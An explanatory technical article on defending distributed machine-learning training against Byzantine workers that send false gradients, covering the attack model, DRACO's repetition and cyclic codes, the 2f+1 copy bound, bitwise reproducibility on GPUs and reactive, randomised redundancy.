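# Coded redundancy and robust aggregation as defences against Byzantine workers in distributed training

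## What goes wrong in distributed training when some workers send false gradients?

Byzantine-robust distributed training is the study of how to train one machine learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results. Engineers spread training over many machines because a single machine would take far too long, but each added machine is another place where a chip can fail or an attacker can get in. Training systems usually average the machines' results, which offers no protection because one machine in a thousand can set the average to any value. Researchers have developed two kinds of defence. One repeats the computation on several machines, and the other replaces the average with a more robust method of combining results.

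### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $w$. A loss function $\ell_i(w)$ measures how badly the model does on training example $i$, and training means changing $w$ until the average loss is low. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i(w)$ is the vector of slopes of the loss, one slope per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way lowers it. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample, the mini-batch. If $S_t$ is the mini-batch at step $t$ and $\eta$ the step size, the update is

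$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

A sum is easy to split. In the standard arrangement one machine, the server, keeps the model, and $n$ other machines, the workers, compute gradients. The server starts a round by sending $w_t$ to every worker. Worker $j$ computes the average gradient $g_j$ over its share of the mini-batch and sends it back. The server waits for everyone, averages the $n$ vectors and takes the step

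$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j.$$

When the shares are equal, this is the same update a single machine would have made. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) lists TensorFlow and PyTorch among the frameworks with this architecture.

### Why one false gradient is enough

Suppose workers 1 to $n-1$ are honest and their gradients add up to $G$. Whoever controls worker $n$ wants the server to step along some other vector $U$. Worker $n$ sends $nU - G$, and the average becomes

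$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(G + (nU - G)\bigr) = U.$$

If nine honest workers each send a gradient of 1 for a one-parameter model and a tenth worker sends −19, the average is −1, so the server steps as far as it should, but in the opposite direction. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) describe this attack in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* and point out that it lets one worker force training to converge to any model.

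Giving the workers unequal weights does not help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered every rule of the form $\sum_j \lambda_j g_j$ with non-zero weights $\lambda_j$. The false worker only has to send

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U - \sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\lambda_j g_j\Bigr)$$

and the rule again outputs $U$. So no linear combination of the gradients tolerates even one such worker. The server could of course set $\lambda_n$ to zero, but then it would have to know which worker to silence. A working defence therefore has to be non-linear: how much one vector counts must depend on what the other vectors look like.

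The attack as written has two weaknesses. First, the attacker needs to know the honest gradients, since $G$ appears in the formula. Without them, the attack is less precise, but a large enough vector in any fixed direction can still overwhelm the honest ones. Second, as Yang and colleagues note, the factor of $n$ makes the vector very large when there are many workers, and a server that checks lengths would probably notice. The problem is hard because cleverer attacks send vectors that could pass for honest ones.

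### The Byzantine model

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease studied computer systems where a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper illustrates the problem with generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but some generals are traitors who "may do anything they wish". A solution must ensure that all loyal generals adopt the same plan and that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

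Distributed training poses only part of the Byzantine generals problem. All the workers report to one server, which makes the decision, so they don't have to reach agreement among themselves as long as the server works. The server still has to prevent a few Byzantine workers from causing a bad decision, but the two-thirds threshold no longer applies. Papers on distributed training usually assume only that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, $f < n/2$, as *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) does. If more than half were Byzantine, they could imitate an honest majority.

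Lamport and colleagues suggested a majority vote to protect against a bad plan. A few traitors can then change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, which Lamport and colleagues considered harmless because neither plan could then be called bad. In distributed training, the same kind of influence does harm. If honest workers disagree because their data differ, the right answer is the average of all their gradients, and a false vector that shifts the result towards one group produces a wrong step.

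A Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector of the right length, for any reason. Milder models include crash faults, where a worker behaves correctly until it stops, and stragglers, which are only slow. In both cases the server can see whose answer is missing. With Byzantine workers, every answer arrives and the server does not know which ones are false, which is why *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes adversaries as often harder to handle than stragglers.

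The conference paper *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays, biased local data and outright attackers as reasons why workers send false gradients. The best-documented accidental cause is silent data corruption, in which hardware computes a wrong result and raises no alarm. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites industry reports that Google's Gemini training ran into such disruptions about every one to two weeks, and that Meta counted six such disruptions in a 54-day run.

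In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. The false gradients were mostly close to the true ones, and on the worst machine the error reached about 5% of the true gradient's length. Pretraining loss hardly changed, though the parameters drifted away from those on the healthy machines. During fine-tuning, some of the faulty machines produced loss spikes, which in some cases ruined the model. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults at rates above those seen in practice and found a much wider range of errors. Flipping certain bits while the GPU computed gradients raised the gradient's length from about 2 to anywhere between $10^2$ and $10^{19}$, and in some runs to infinity.

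The size of a fault's initial effect does not reliably predict its eventual damage either. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in different parts of a language model. Faults in the attention queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Their method computes the queries and keys twice on the same machine and compares the results, and elsewhere checks each worker's signal against the median of the other workers' signals. This adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. The overhead can be this low because a temporary hardware fault is unlikely to recur in the same way. A malicious worker, however, can return the same false result every time. An operator worried only about faulty chips may well do better with these checks than with a full Byzantine defence.

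Chen and colleagues assume the other extreme, an adversary with unlimited computing power, the entire data set, the training algorithm and full knowledge of the defences. All the workers it controls cooperate, and its aim may be to wreck the model or to push it towards particular parameter values. A defence that withstands this adversary also withstands any accidental fault, and *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) gives that breadth as the main reason for making no assumption about how faulty machines behave. Poisoned training data are a separate problem, because a worker can compute a correct gradient from them.

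### What the adversary can choose and know

Published guarantees depend heavily on who picks the Byzantine workers, how much the adversary knows about the division of work, and whether the server is trustworthy. The term "Byzantine" specifies none of these, only what a worker may send.

Suppose fifteen workers are split into five groups of three. The members of a group compute the same gradient, and the server takes a majority vote in each group. Two Byzantine workers in the same group win that group's vote. Two Byzantine workers chosen at random share a group with probability 1/7, but an adversary who chooses them and knows the groups will always pick two from the same group.

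Rajput and colleagues assume a fixed set of Byzantine workers and have the server form the groups at random, which puts them in the favourable case. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy let the adversary choose any $f$ workers, and choose again in every round. They say the adversaries in DRACO and DETOX can attack only a random set of workers. That is true of DETOX, but Chen and colleagues define DRACO's tolerance as recovering the correct sum whichever workers are false, as long as no more than $f$ are. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) also allows the set to change from round to round. When the set changes, the server can't defend itself by watching the workers for a while and expelling the bad ones.

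An adversary that can choose which workers to corrupt needs to know the task assignment to benefit from that choice. If the server draws the groups at random and the adversary must commit before learning them, choosing is no better than chance. But the assignment is hard to keep secret. Two colluding workers that receive the same batch can compare batches and discover that they share a group, and this knowledge stays useful if the groups are fixed for the whole run, as they are in DETOX. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy cautiously assume that the adversary knows every worker's assignment. Where each worker has its own task and the server treats all answers alike, there are no groups to discover, and it matters much less which $f$ workers are bad. An attacker there benefits from seeing the other workers' gradients and knowing the rule for combining them, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it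 can do both.

Nearly all of this work assumes that the server can be trusted. Blanchard and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and add that state-machine replication, in which several copies of the server carry out the same steps, could remove this single point of failure. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) drops the assumption. Decentralised training has no server, so the workers exchange messages among themselves and again face the Byzantine generals' problem of reaching agreement. Privacy requires a different kind of trust, since a hospital might trust a server to compute correctly but still refuse to give it private data.

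### Who holds the data

In DETOX the server owns the training data and can access all of it. This is normal in a datacentre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes datacentre training as using centrally stored data, typically with 1 to 1,000 machines, any of which can receive any part of the data. The server can therefore give the same examples to three workers, or to all of them, if the operator accepts the extra computation.

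In federated learning, by contrast, the data originate with the participants, such as phones or hospitals, and in the usual sense of the term they stay there. According to Li and colleagues, distributed training spreads the work to use the computing power of many devices, whereas federated learning has to spread the work because the data are already spread out. The definition has since loosened. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) defines the field by privacy principles, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system built on trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas of a processor meant to shield data from the machine's own operator. A defence that repeats computations depends on whether a second worker may compute on the same data.

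Who owns the data also affects how similar the honest gradients are. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest workers draw their examples independently from the same source, so that their gradients scatter around the true gradient. A server that owns the data can achieve this by shuffling it. Without shuffling, honest gradients can differ more widely even in a datacentre, for example when each subset comes from a different region, as Li and colleagues describe. In a federation of hospitals nobody can shuffle the data, so an honest hospital with unusual patients may send a gradient that looks like an attack.

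### Two families of defence

In coded redundancy, an average of $r$ workers compute each gradient. Honest workers with the same model and the same examples should return the same vector, so if their answers differ, at least one is false. With enough copies, the server can decode the exact sum it would have received if every worker were honest. The workers do about $r$ times as much computation as they would without redundancy.

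Robust aggregation leaves $r$ at 1 and changes only how the server combines the workers' gradients. The server replaces the average with a rule such as a median, which a minority of vectors cannot move far. Workers do no extra computation, but the result only approximates the honest average. Li and colleagues stress that when the workers' data differ, the resulting error persists however long training runs.

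In 2019, Rajput and colleagues divided the defences into redundancy and robust aggregation to introduce DETOX, which combines the two. In DETOX, small groups of workers first vote on each gradient, and a robust rule then combines the winning gradients. Liu made a similar distinction in 2021 between algorithms that tolerate faulty machines and schemes that assign redundant work.

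## How can redundant computation recover the exact gradient?

When several workers compute the same gradient, the server can compare their answers and discard the false ones. The codes that make this efficient grew out of a milder problem, workers that are merely slow. Tandon, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Coding*, wanted the server to take its step without waiting for the last machines to finish. In their smallest example, three workers share three gradients. Each worker computes two of them and sends one combination:

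$$z_1 = \tfrac12 g_1 + g_2,\qquad z_2 = g_2 - g_3,\qquad z_3 = \tfrac12 g_1 + g_3.$$

Any two of these vectors give the full sum, because $z_1+z_3$, $2z_1-z_2$ and $z_2+2z_3$ all equal $g_1+g_2+g_3$. The server uses whichever two arrive first. In general, with $s+1$ copies of each gradient, the server can ignore any $s$ slow workers. Fewer copies are not enough, because the $s$ slow workers might be the only ones that hold some gradient.

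If all three answers arrive but one is false, the three formulas give three different sums. The server can detect that an answer is false, because correct answers satisfy $z_1 - z_3 = z_2$, but it can't tell which worker sent it. Coding theorists call a missing answer an erasure and a false one an error.

DRACO, the scheme of Chen and colleagues, extends gradient coding from missing answers to wrong ones. In their introductory example, four workers each compute three of four gradients, and a code lets the server recover the sum from any two answers. If one worker is Byzantine, the three pairs of honest workers give the same sum, while the three pairs that include the Byzantine worker give three different wrong sums. The server takes the sum that the most pairs produce. This search becomes impractical as the cluster grows. With 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, there are 1,221,759 possible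 sets of Byzantine workers. DRACO's two practical codes find the wrong answers without trying every combination.

### Assignment, encoder and decoder

One of the three parts of a DRACO system is the assignment matrix $\mathbf{A}$, which has a 1 in row $j$ and column $k$ if worker $j$ computes gradient $g_k$, and a 0 otherwise. For simplicity, there are $n$ workers and $n$ gradients, though each $g_k$ may be a sum over many training examples. The redundancy $r$ is the number of ones in $\mathbf{A}$ divided by $n$.

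The encoder $E_j$ combines worker $j$'s gradients into a single vector $z_j$ of the same length as one gradient, so the worker computes more but sends no more than it would without redundancy. An honest worker sends $z_j$, and a Byzantine worker sends $z_j$ plus an arbitrary error vector. The server applies the decoder $D$ to the $n$ vectors it receives. The system tolerates $f$ Byzantine workers if $D$ returns exactly $g_1 + \dots + g_n$ for any choice of $f$ Byzantine workers and any error vectors.

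Ordinary SGD fits this description too, with the identity matrix as $\mathbf{A}$ and the average as $D$. Robust aggregation changes only $D$, whereas coded redundancy also changes $\mathbf{A}$.

### Why 2f + 1 copies

Chen and colleagues proved that every system of this kind that tolerates $f$ Byzantine workers needs at least $2f+1$ copies of each individual gradient, so $r \ge 2f+1$. Their proof constructs two situations that the server cannot tell apart.

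Suppose that only $2f$ workers compute $g_1$, and split them into two halves of $f$ workers each.

- In the first situation, every entry of the true $g_1$ is $+1$. The first half is Byzantine, and its workers send exactly what they would have sent if every entry were $-1$.
- In the second situation, every entry of the true $g_1$ is $-1$. Now the second half is Byzantine, and its workers send what they would have sent if every entry were $+1$.

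All other gradients are the same in both situations. In each, the first half's messages are consistent with every entry of $g_1$ being $-1$, the second half's with every entry being $+1$, and no other worker's message depends on $g_1$. The decoder therefore gets the same input and returns the same output in both. The correct sums differ by 2 in every entry, so that output is wrong in at least one situation. With one more copy, at least $f+1$ honest workers and at most $f$ Byzantine workers would hold $g_1$.

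This argument applies to any encoder and decoder, but it assumes that the server's only information is one message from each worker. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) shows that $f+1$ copies are enough if the server can also send workers follow-up queries and recompute a few gradients itself.

Since no gradient can have more than $n$ copies, the bound also implies $f \le (n-1)/2$. At that limit every worker computes the entire batch, and distributing the work no longer saves time.

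### The repetition code

DRACO's simpler code divides the workers into $n/r$ groups of $r = 2f+1$. With $n = 15$ and $f = 2$, this makes three groups of five, and the assignment matrix is

$$\mathbf{A} = \begin{bmatrix} \mathbf{1}_{5\times 5} & \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{0} \\ \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{1}_{5\times 5} & \mathbf{0} \\ \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{1}_{5\times 5} \end{bmatrix}.$$

Workers 1 to 5 each compute $g_1$ to $g_5$ and send the sum of the five. Workers 6 to 10 do the same for $g_6$ to $g_{10}$, and workers 11 to 15 for the rest. The server takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the three majority results. Even if both Byzantine workers are in the same group and send the same false vector, the three honest workers in that group outvote them and the server still gets the correct sum.

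Gradients can have billions of entries, so the server should avoid comparing every answer with every other. Chen and colleagues use the Boyer–Moore majority algorithm, which reads each answer once and keeps one candidate and a counter. An answer equal to the candidate raises the counter by one, and a different answer lowers it by one. When the counter is at zero, the next answer becomes the new candidate. Each decrease cancels two unequal answers, so a majority can never cancel out completely, and the last candidate is the majority answer. The server's total work grows in proportion to $n$ times the length of a gradient.

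### The cyclic code

The cyclic code doesn't need $n$ to be a multiple of $2f+1$, as the repetition code does. It arranges the gradients in a circle and assigns each worker $2f+1$ consecutive ones. With $n = 15$ and $f = 2$, worker 1 computes $g_1$ to $g_5$, worker 2 computes $g_2$ to $g_6$, and so on up to worker 15, which computes $g_{15}$ and $g_1$ to $g_4$. Five workers again compute each gradient, but no two workers have the same task, so the server can't simply compare their answers. It needs a code in which honest answers satisfy a known relation that it can check.

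Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients, and let $\mathbf{W}$ hold the weights, so that worker $j$ combines its gradients using column $j$. If $\mathbf{N}$ contains the errors, with at most $f$ non-zero columns, the server receives

$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{W} + \mathbf{N}.$$

The weights come from the matrix $\mathbf{C}$ of the inverse discrete Fourier transform, whose rows are sampled waves of different frequencies. Let $\mathbf{C}_L$ be its first $n-2f$ rows and $\mathbf{C}_R$ its last $2f$ rows. Chen and colleagues set

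$$\mathbf{W} = [\,\mathbf{Q}\;\;\mathbf{1}\,]\,\mathbf{C}_L ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. They choose $\mathbf{Q}$ so that $\mathbf{W}$ has a zero wherever a worker doesn't hold a gradient. For each gradient there are $n-2f-1$ such zeros and equally many free entries in $\mathbf{Q}$, so a solution exists.

The rows of a Fourier matrix are orthogonal to one another. Writing $\dagger$ for the conjugate transpose, $\mathbf{C}_L\mathbf{C}_R^\dagger = \mathbf{0}$, and therefore

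$$\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{C}_R^\dagger = \mathbf{N}\,\mathbf{C}_R^\dagger .$$

The honest gradients have vanished, and what remains depends only on the errors. The server decodes in four steps:

1. It draws a random vector as long as a gradient and takes its inner product with each answer. This shrinks the problem to one number per worker. A non-zero error vector stays non-zero under this projection with probability 1.
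2. It multiplies the $n$ numbers by $\mathbf{C}_R^\dagger$, which leaves $2f$ numbers that depend only on the errors. These are $2f$ of the $n$ Fourier coefficients of a list that has at most $f$ non-zero entries, one for each Byzantine worker.
3. It works out the other coefficients. A list with $f$ non-zero entries has Fourier coefficients that are sums of $f$ waves, and such a sequence obeys a linear recurrence with $f$ terms. The server solves an $f \times f$ linear system for the recurrence, extends the sequence to all $n$ coefficients and transforms back. The non-zero entries identify the Byzantine workers.
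4. It discards those workers' answers, solves another linear system for weights $b$ that satisfy $\mathbf{W}_U b = \mathbf{1}$, where $U$ is the set of remaining workers, and computes $\mathbf{R}_U b = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{W}_U b = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{1}$. This is the sum of all the gradients.

In the example with $f=2$, step 2 leaves four numbers, which are enough to determine two unknown positions and two unknown sizes. Step 4 always has a solution because any $n-2f$ columns of $\mathbf{C}_L$ are linearly independent, and at least $n-f$ workers remain.

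The server must keep the random vector secret until the answers arrive. An attacker who knew it could send an error at right angles to it, which the projection would turn into zero. Complex weights would double the size of each message, but a worker can avoid this by packing half of each gradient into the real part and half into the imaginary part.

### What exact recovery guarantees, and when it fails

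As long as no more than $f$ workers are Byzantine, the server takes the same step it would have taken if all the workers were honest. Given the same batches and step sizes, training therefore produces the same sequence of models, and any theorem about honest training applies without a new proof. For example, SGD with DRACO converges at the same rate as plain SGD on a non-convex loss. The same holds for accelerated methods and any other optimiser that uses the data only through sums of gradients. The set of Byzantine workers may change from round to round, because the server decodes each round separately.

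Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 workers in Amazon's cloud. In each round they picked one, three or five workers at random and had them send either the true gradient multiplied by −100 or a large constant vector. DRACO converged in every experiment. When the workers sent reversed gradients, a defence based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients) never reached 90% accuracy with the image network ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 data set. The theorem already covers far worse attacks, so for DRACO the runs mainly confirm that the implementation works.

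The guarantee no longer holds with $f+1$ Byzantine workers. Suppose that $f+1$ Byzantine workers all hold $g_1$ and act as if its value were some vector $V$ of their choice, while the other $f$ holders use the true $g_1$. The server then receives the same messages as it would if $g_1$ were $V$ and those $f$ honest workers were the Byzantine ones. A decoder that tolerates $f$ errors must therefore return the sum with $V$ in place of $g_1$. The attackers can thus move the result to any point they like, and the server cannot detect this because the messages are consistent with $f$ correctable errors.

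In the example with three groups of five, three colluding workers in one group can outvote the other two. If faults strike three workers at random, all three fall in the same group with probability $30/455$, or about 7%, and even then they prevail only if their false answers match. Six Byzantine workers do no harm if there are two in each group. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy consider the need for $2f+1$ copies very restrictive when up to half the workers might be Byzantine. DRACO suits an operator who is confident that $f$ is small.

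### Cheaper codes for linear models

For some simple models the cost drops sharply. Data, Song and Diggavi (2019), in *Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization*, studied generalised linear models, a class that includes linear and logistic regression. In such a model, the loss on example $x_i$ depends on the parameters only through the inner product of $x_i$ and $w$. If the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ are the training examples, the gradient is

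$$\nabla L(w) = \mathbf{X}^{\top}\,\ell'(\mathbf{X}w),$$

where $\ell'$ takes the derivative of the loss separately for each example, and constant factors don't matter. The workers first compute $\mathbf{X}w$. The server applies $\ell'$ itself, which is cheap, and sends the result back. The workers then multiply it by $\mathbf{X}^\top$. All the heavy work consists of multiplying a fixed matrix by a changing vector. Since matrix multiplication is linear, the server can encode the data once, before training starts, instead of encoding gradients in every round.

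A small example shows what this saves. Split $\mathbf{X}$ into two halves, $\mathbf{X}_1$ and $\mathbf{X}_2$, and give four workers the matrices

$$\mathbf{X}_1,\qquad \mathbf{X}_2,\qquad \mathbf{X}_1+\mathbf{X}_2,\qquad \mathbf{X}_1+2\mathbf{X}_2 .$$

Suppose that $\mathbf{X}_1w = 3$ and $\mathbf{X}_2w = 5$, so the honest answers are 3, 5, 8 and 13. If the second worker sends 9 instead of 5, the other three answers are still consistent with each other, but any three that include the 9 are not. The server therefore identifies the 9 as false and recovers 5 from the rest. Together, the four workers store twice the original data and do twice the original work, compared with three times for plain copies.

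This doesn't contradict DRACO's lower bound, because the half $\mathbf{X}_1$ still affects the answers of three workers, which is $2f+1$ for $f=1$. The saving comes from mixing the data before the computation. The third worker performs one multiplication on $\mathbf{X}_1+\mathbf{X}_2$, whereas a DRACO worker would have to compute two separate gradients and then add them.

The full scheme encodes both $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{X}^\top$ and stores $2n/(n-2f)$ times the original data. For $n = 1000$ and $f = 100$, this is 2.5 times the original data, compared with 201 times for DRACO. For $n = 150$ and $f = 50$, it is 6 times, compared with 101. To find the false answers, the server again takes a random combination and then uses a matrix that cancels every honest contribution, so it solves only one small decoding problem per multiplication.

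Each step of the scheme takes two rounds of messages, and encoding takes about $2f+1$ times as long as handing out the raw data. The scheme can withstand a different set of Byzantine workers in each round, but only if they don't alter their stored data. Data and colleagues point out that an adversary who moved from worker to worker and overwrote the data would eventually corrupt all of it.

None of this works for neural networks, because they apply a non-linear function between layers. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to 3 and −5 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but applied to their sum, −2, it gives 0. For the same reason, the sum of two examples' gradients cannot be reliably recovered from the gradient on a mixture of the examples. Hofmeister and colleagues therefore rule out codes for linear and polynomial functions in machine learning, including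 Lagrange coding, which handles polynomials. In principle, one could encode each layer's matrix multiplication separately, but the weights and the layer's inputs both change at every step, so the encoding would have to be redone each time, with an exchange of messages at every layer. DRACO avoids the problem by mixing gradients only after the workers have computed them, when they only need to be added.

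### Making honest copies agree bit for bit

The repetition code assumes that honest workers with the same task return identical vectors, but on real hardware they may not. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, $(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1$ gives 16,777,216 because each added 1 is lost to rounding, while $16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1)$ gives 16,777,218. Computing a gradient involves a huge number of such sums, and a GPU splits each one across thousands of parallel units.

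These differences are far too small to hurt training, but they can make a majority vote fail. If five answers all differ in their last bits, the Boyer–Moore algorithm returns whichever comes last, even if a Byzantine worker sent it. Picking the most frequent answer does no better, because two Byzantine workers that send identical vectors outvote three honest workers whose vectors differ slightly.

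The order of additions can vary even between two runs on one machine, if parallel threads add to a running total as they finish. It also depends on how many GPUs share the model and on which routine the software selects for a given operation. Other differences come from the hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several:

- Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ in one instruction and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again.
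- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, and NVIDIA's keep them by default.
- The same random seed produces different random numbers on different platforms.

*Hawkeye* (2026) reports that Tensor Cores, the matrix-multiplication units in NVIDIA GPUs, add up products in ways specific to each implementation.

The difficulty depends on how uniform the cluster is. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where one machine repeats its own result, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine produce the same bits. Determinism will normally be enough if all the workers in a group have the same GPU model, software and way of splitting up the work. PyTorch has a deterministic mode that swaps in deterministic operations and stops with an error where none exists. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that this mode's guarantee covers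 only one release on one platform. The same paper describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end, so determinism is compatible with training at the frontier. The overhead can also be small. A comparison in *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2% for the deterministic version of Megatron Core, a library for training large models.

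Bit-identical results are harder to obtain on mixed hardware. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, does not guarantee them across GPU architectures for any routine. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) needed such agreement for a closely related problem, in which a client hires several untrusted computing providers and compares their results. Its RepOps library performs floating-point operations in the same order on all hardware. This added about 60% to the running time when training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA A100.

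Donaghy and colleagues later used RepOps to train a complete language model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone could replay a training step on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU and get the same bits. Where the platforms behave differently, the library makes them all behave like the least capable one. It computes each random number directly from the seed and a position that no longer depends on how a GPU divides the work. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with optimised PyTorch. A DRACO cluster that also computed every gradient five times would need roughly 26 to 34 times the computing time of an unprotected one.

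Rhyner and colleagues reduce this overhead for training in a 4-bit number format by making the order of additions irrelevant instead of fixing it. If every partial sum fits into the 24 significant bits of a 32-bit number, nothing is rounded, and any order gives the same result. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplications met this condition. The system checks the condition using statistics collected while converting numbers to the 4-bit format, and computes the remaining results with slower, exact routines. For attention and most weight gradients, it skips the check and uses the exact routines. Over 200 training steps, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical bits. The method added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step with larger inputs and up to 77.3% with smaller ones, which is modest compared with a fivefold increase in computation.

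The alternative is to tolerate small differences. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy made sure in their experiments that honest copies matched exactly, but suggested grouping nearly equal answers into clusters and accepting the largest cluster. The tolerance can be small because the server sends every worker the same model at the start of each round, which keeps rounding differences between workers from building up. But it has to cover the largest difference between honest copies, and low precision widens that difference. When Rhyner and colleagues spread a model over four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in the 4-bit format as in the common 16-bit one. A Byzantine worker can also send a vector just inside the tolerance, so the server recovers the gradient only approximately, though with a small and known error.

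The cyclic code always needs a tolerance because its weights are irrational numbers that a computer has to round. After decoding, even an honest worker's entry is tiny rather than exactly zero, so the server needs a threshold to decide which entries count as errors. Only the repetition code, run on reproducible operations, can return the honest sum exactly, down to the last bit.

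## Can exact recovery be had with fewer copies?

DRACO's workers compute every gradient $2f+1$ times in every round, even when no worker sends a false vector. The server needs that many copies to identify the correct gradient, but only $f+1$ to detect that a copy is false, which is six instead of eleven for $f=5$. At least one of the $f+1$ copies comes from an honest worker, so if they all agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, at least one is false, but the server can't necessarily identify which workers are responsible. With only $f$ copies, all of them might come from Byzantine workers, who could send the same false vector undetected.

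The server can therefore start with $f+1$ copies and order more work only after a disagreement, an approach called reactive redundancy. Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Distributed Computing*, describe a long-standing version from volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home. These projects give each task to two workers and, if the answers differ, add workers until a majority agrees. This worked well against isolated cheats but fails when many workers collude, because two colluders with the same task can agree on a false answer.

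### Finding the culprit

Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, applied the idea to SGD. Their smallest example has at most one Byzantine worker and uses a code much like that of Tandon and colleagues, in which each of three workers computes two of three gradients:

$$c_1 = g_1 + 2g_2,\qquad c_2 = -g_2 + g_3,\qquad c_3 = -g_1 - 2g_3.$$

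Any two answers again give the full sum, because

$$c_1 + c_2 \;=\; -(c_2 + c_3) \;=\; \tfrac12(c_1 - c_3) \;=\; g_1 + g_2 + g_3.$$

If the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, the honest answers are 5, 1 and −7, and all three decodings give 6. If worker 3 sends −5 instead of −7, the decodings give 6, 4 and 5. The server can't yet tell which sum is right. It is 6 if worker 3 is Byzantine, 4 if worker 1 is, and 5 if worker 2 is.

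To find out which worker is wrong, the server has each worker compute the one gradient it has not yet computed. Every worker can then work out what the other two should have sent. Workers 1 and 2 both report that $c_3$ should be −7, so they outvote worker 3. The server uses the sum 6 and excludes worker 3 from the rest of the training.

For larger clusters, Gupta and Vaidya use plain copies. The server assigns each gradient to $f+1$ workers and compares their answers. If the copies of a gradient differ, $f$ more workers compute it, and the majority of the $2f+1$ copies gives the correct value and identifies every worker that sent a different one. The server then removes those workers. Each disagreement removes at least one Byzantine worker, so at most $f$ rounds need the extra copies, and all other rounds use $f+1$ copies or fewer. Every update is still exact. Gupta and Vaidya note that no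 deterministic scheme can achieve this with fewer than $f+1$ copies in every round.

Expulsion makes bit-for-bit agreement between honest workers even more important. If two honest copies differ in their last bits, the server may permanently expel an honest worker. It will also expel a worker whose chip made a single transient error, unless the operator allows second chances.

### Checking only some of the rounds

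Gupta and Vaidya's randomised scheme uses fewer than $f+1$ copies of each gradient on average. In a normal round each gradient has one copy, as in unprotected training. After the answers arrive, the server checks the round with probability $q$, using the procedure above. It must wait until then to decide, because workers that knew which rounds it would check could cheat in the others.

Gupta and Vaidya measure cost by computation efficiency, the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number computed. It is 1 in an unchecked round and at worst $1/(2f+1)$ in a checked one, so the expected efficiency is at least

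$$(1-q) + \frac{q}{2f+1} \;=\; 1 - q\,\frac{2f}{2f+1}.$$

For $f=5$ and $q=0.1$ this is about 0.91, compared with $1/6$ for the deterministic scheme and $1/11$ for DRACO. The figure makes the scheme look somewhat better than it is, because it averages a ratio over rounds, and one round with eleven copies takes as much work as eleven ordinary rounds. In terms of total work, the worst case is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 11 = 2$ copies per gradient. Since there can be at most five alarms, a long run needs closer to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 6 = 1.5$ copies, still far fewer than the deterministic scheme's six or DRACO's eleven.

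Suppose a Byzantine worker cheats in each round with probability $p$. The server catches it in a given round with probability $qp$, so the chance that it remains undetected after $t$ rounds is at most

$$(1 - qp)^t.$$

With $q=0.1$, a worker that always cheats has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for 44 rounds. For a worker that cheats in one round out of ten, the chance takes 459 rounds to fall that low, but cheating less often doesn't let it do more damage. Each false gradient has a one-in-ten chance of falling in a checked round, so on average nine get through before the server catches the worker, however far apart they are.

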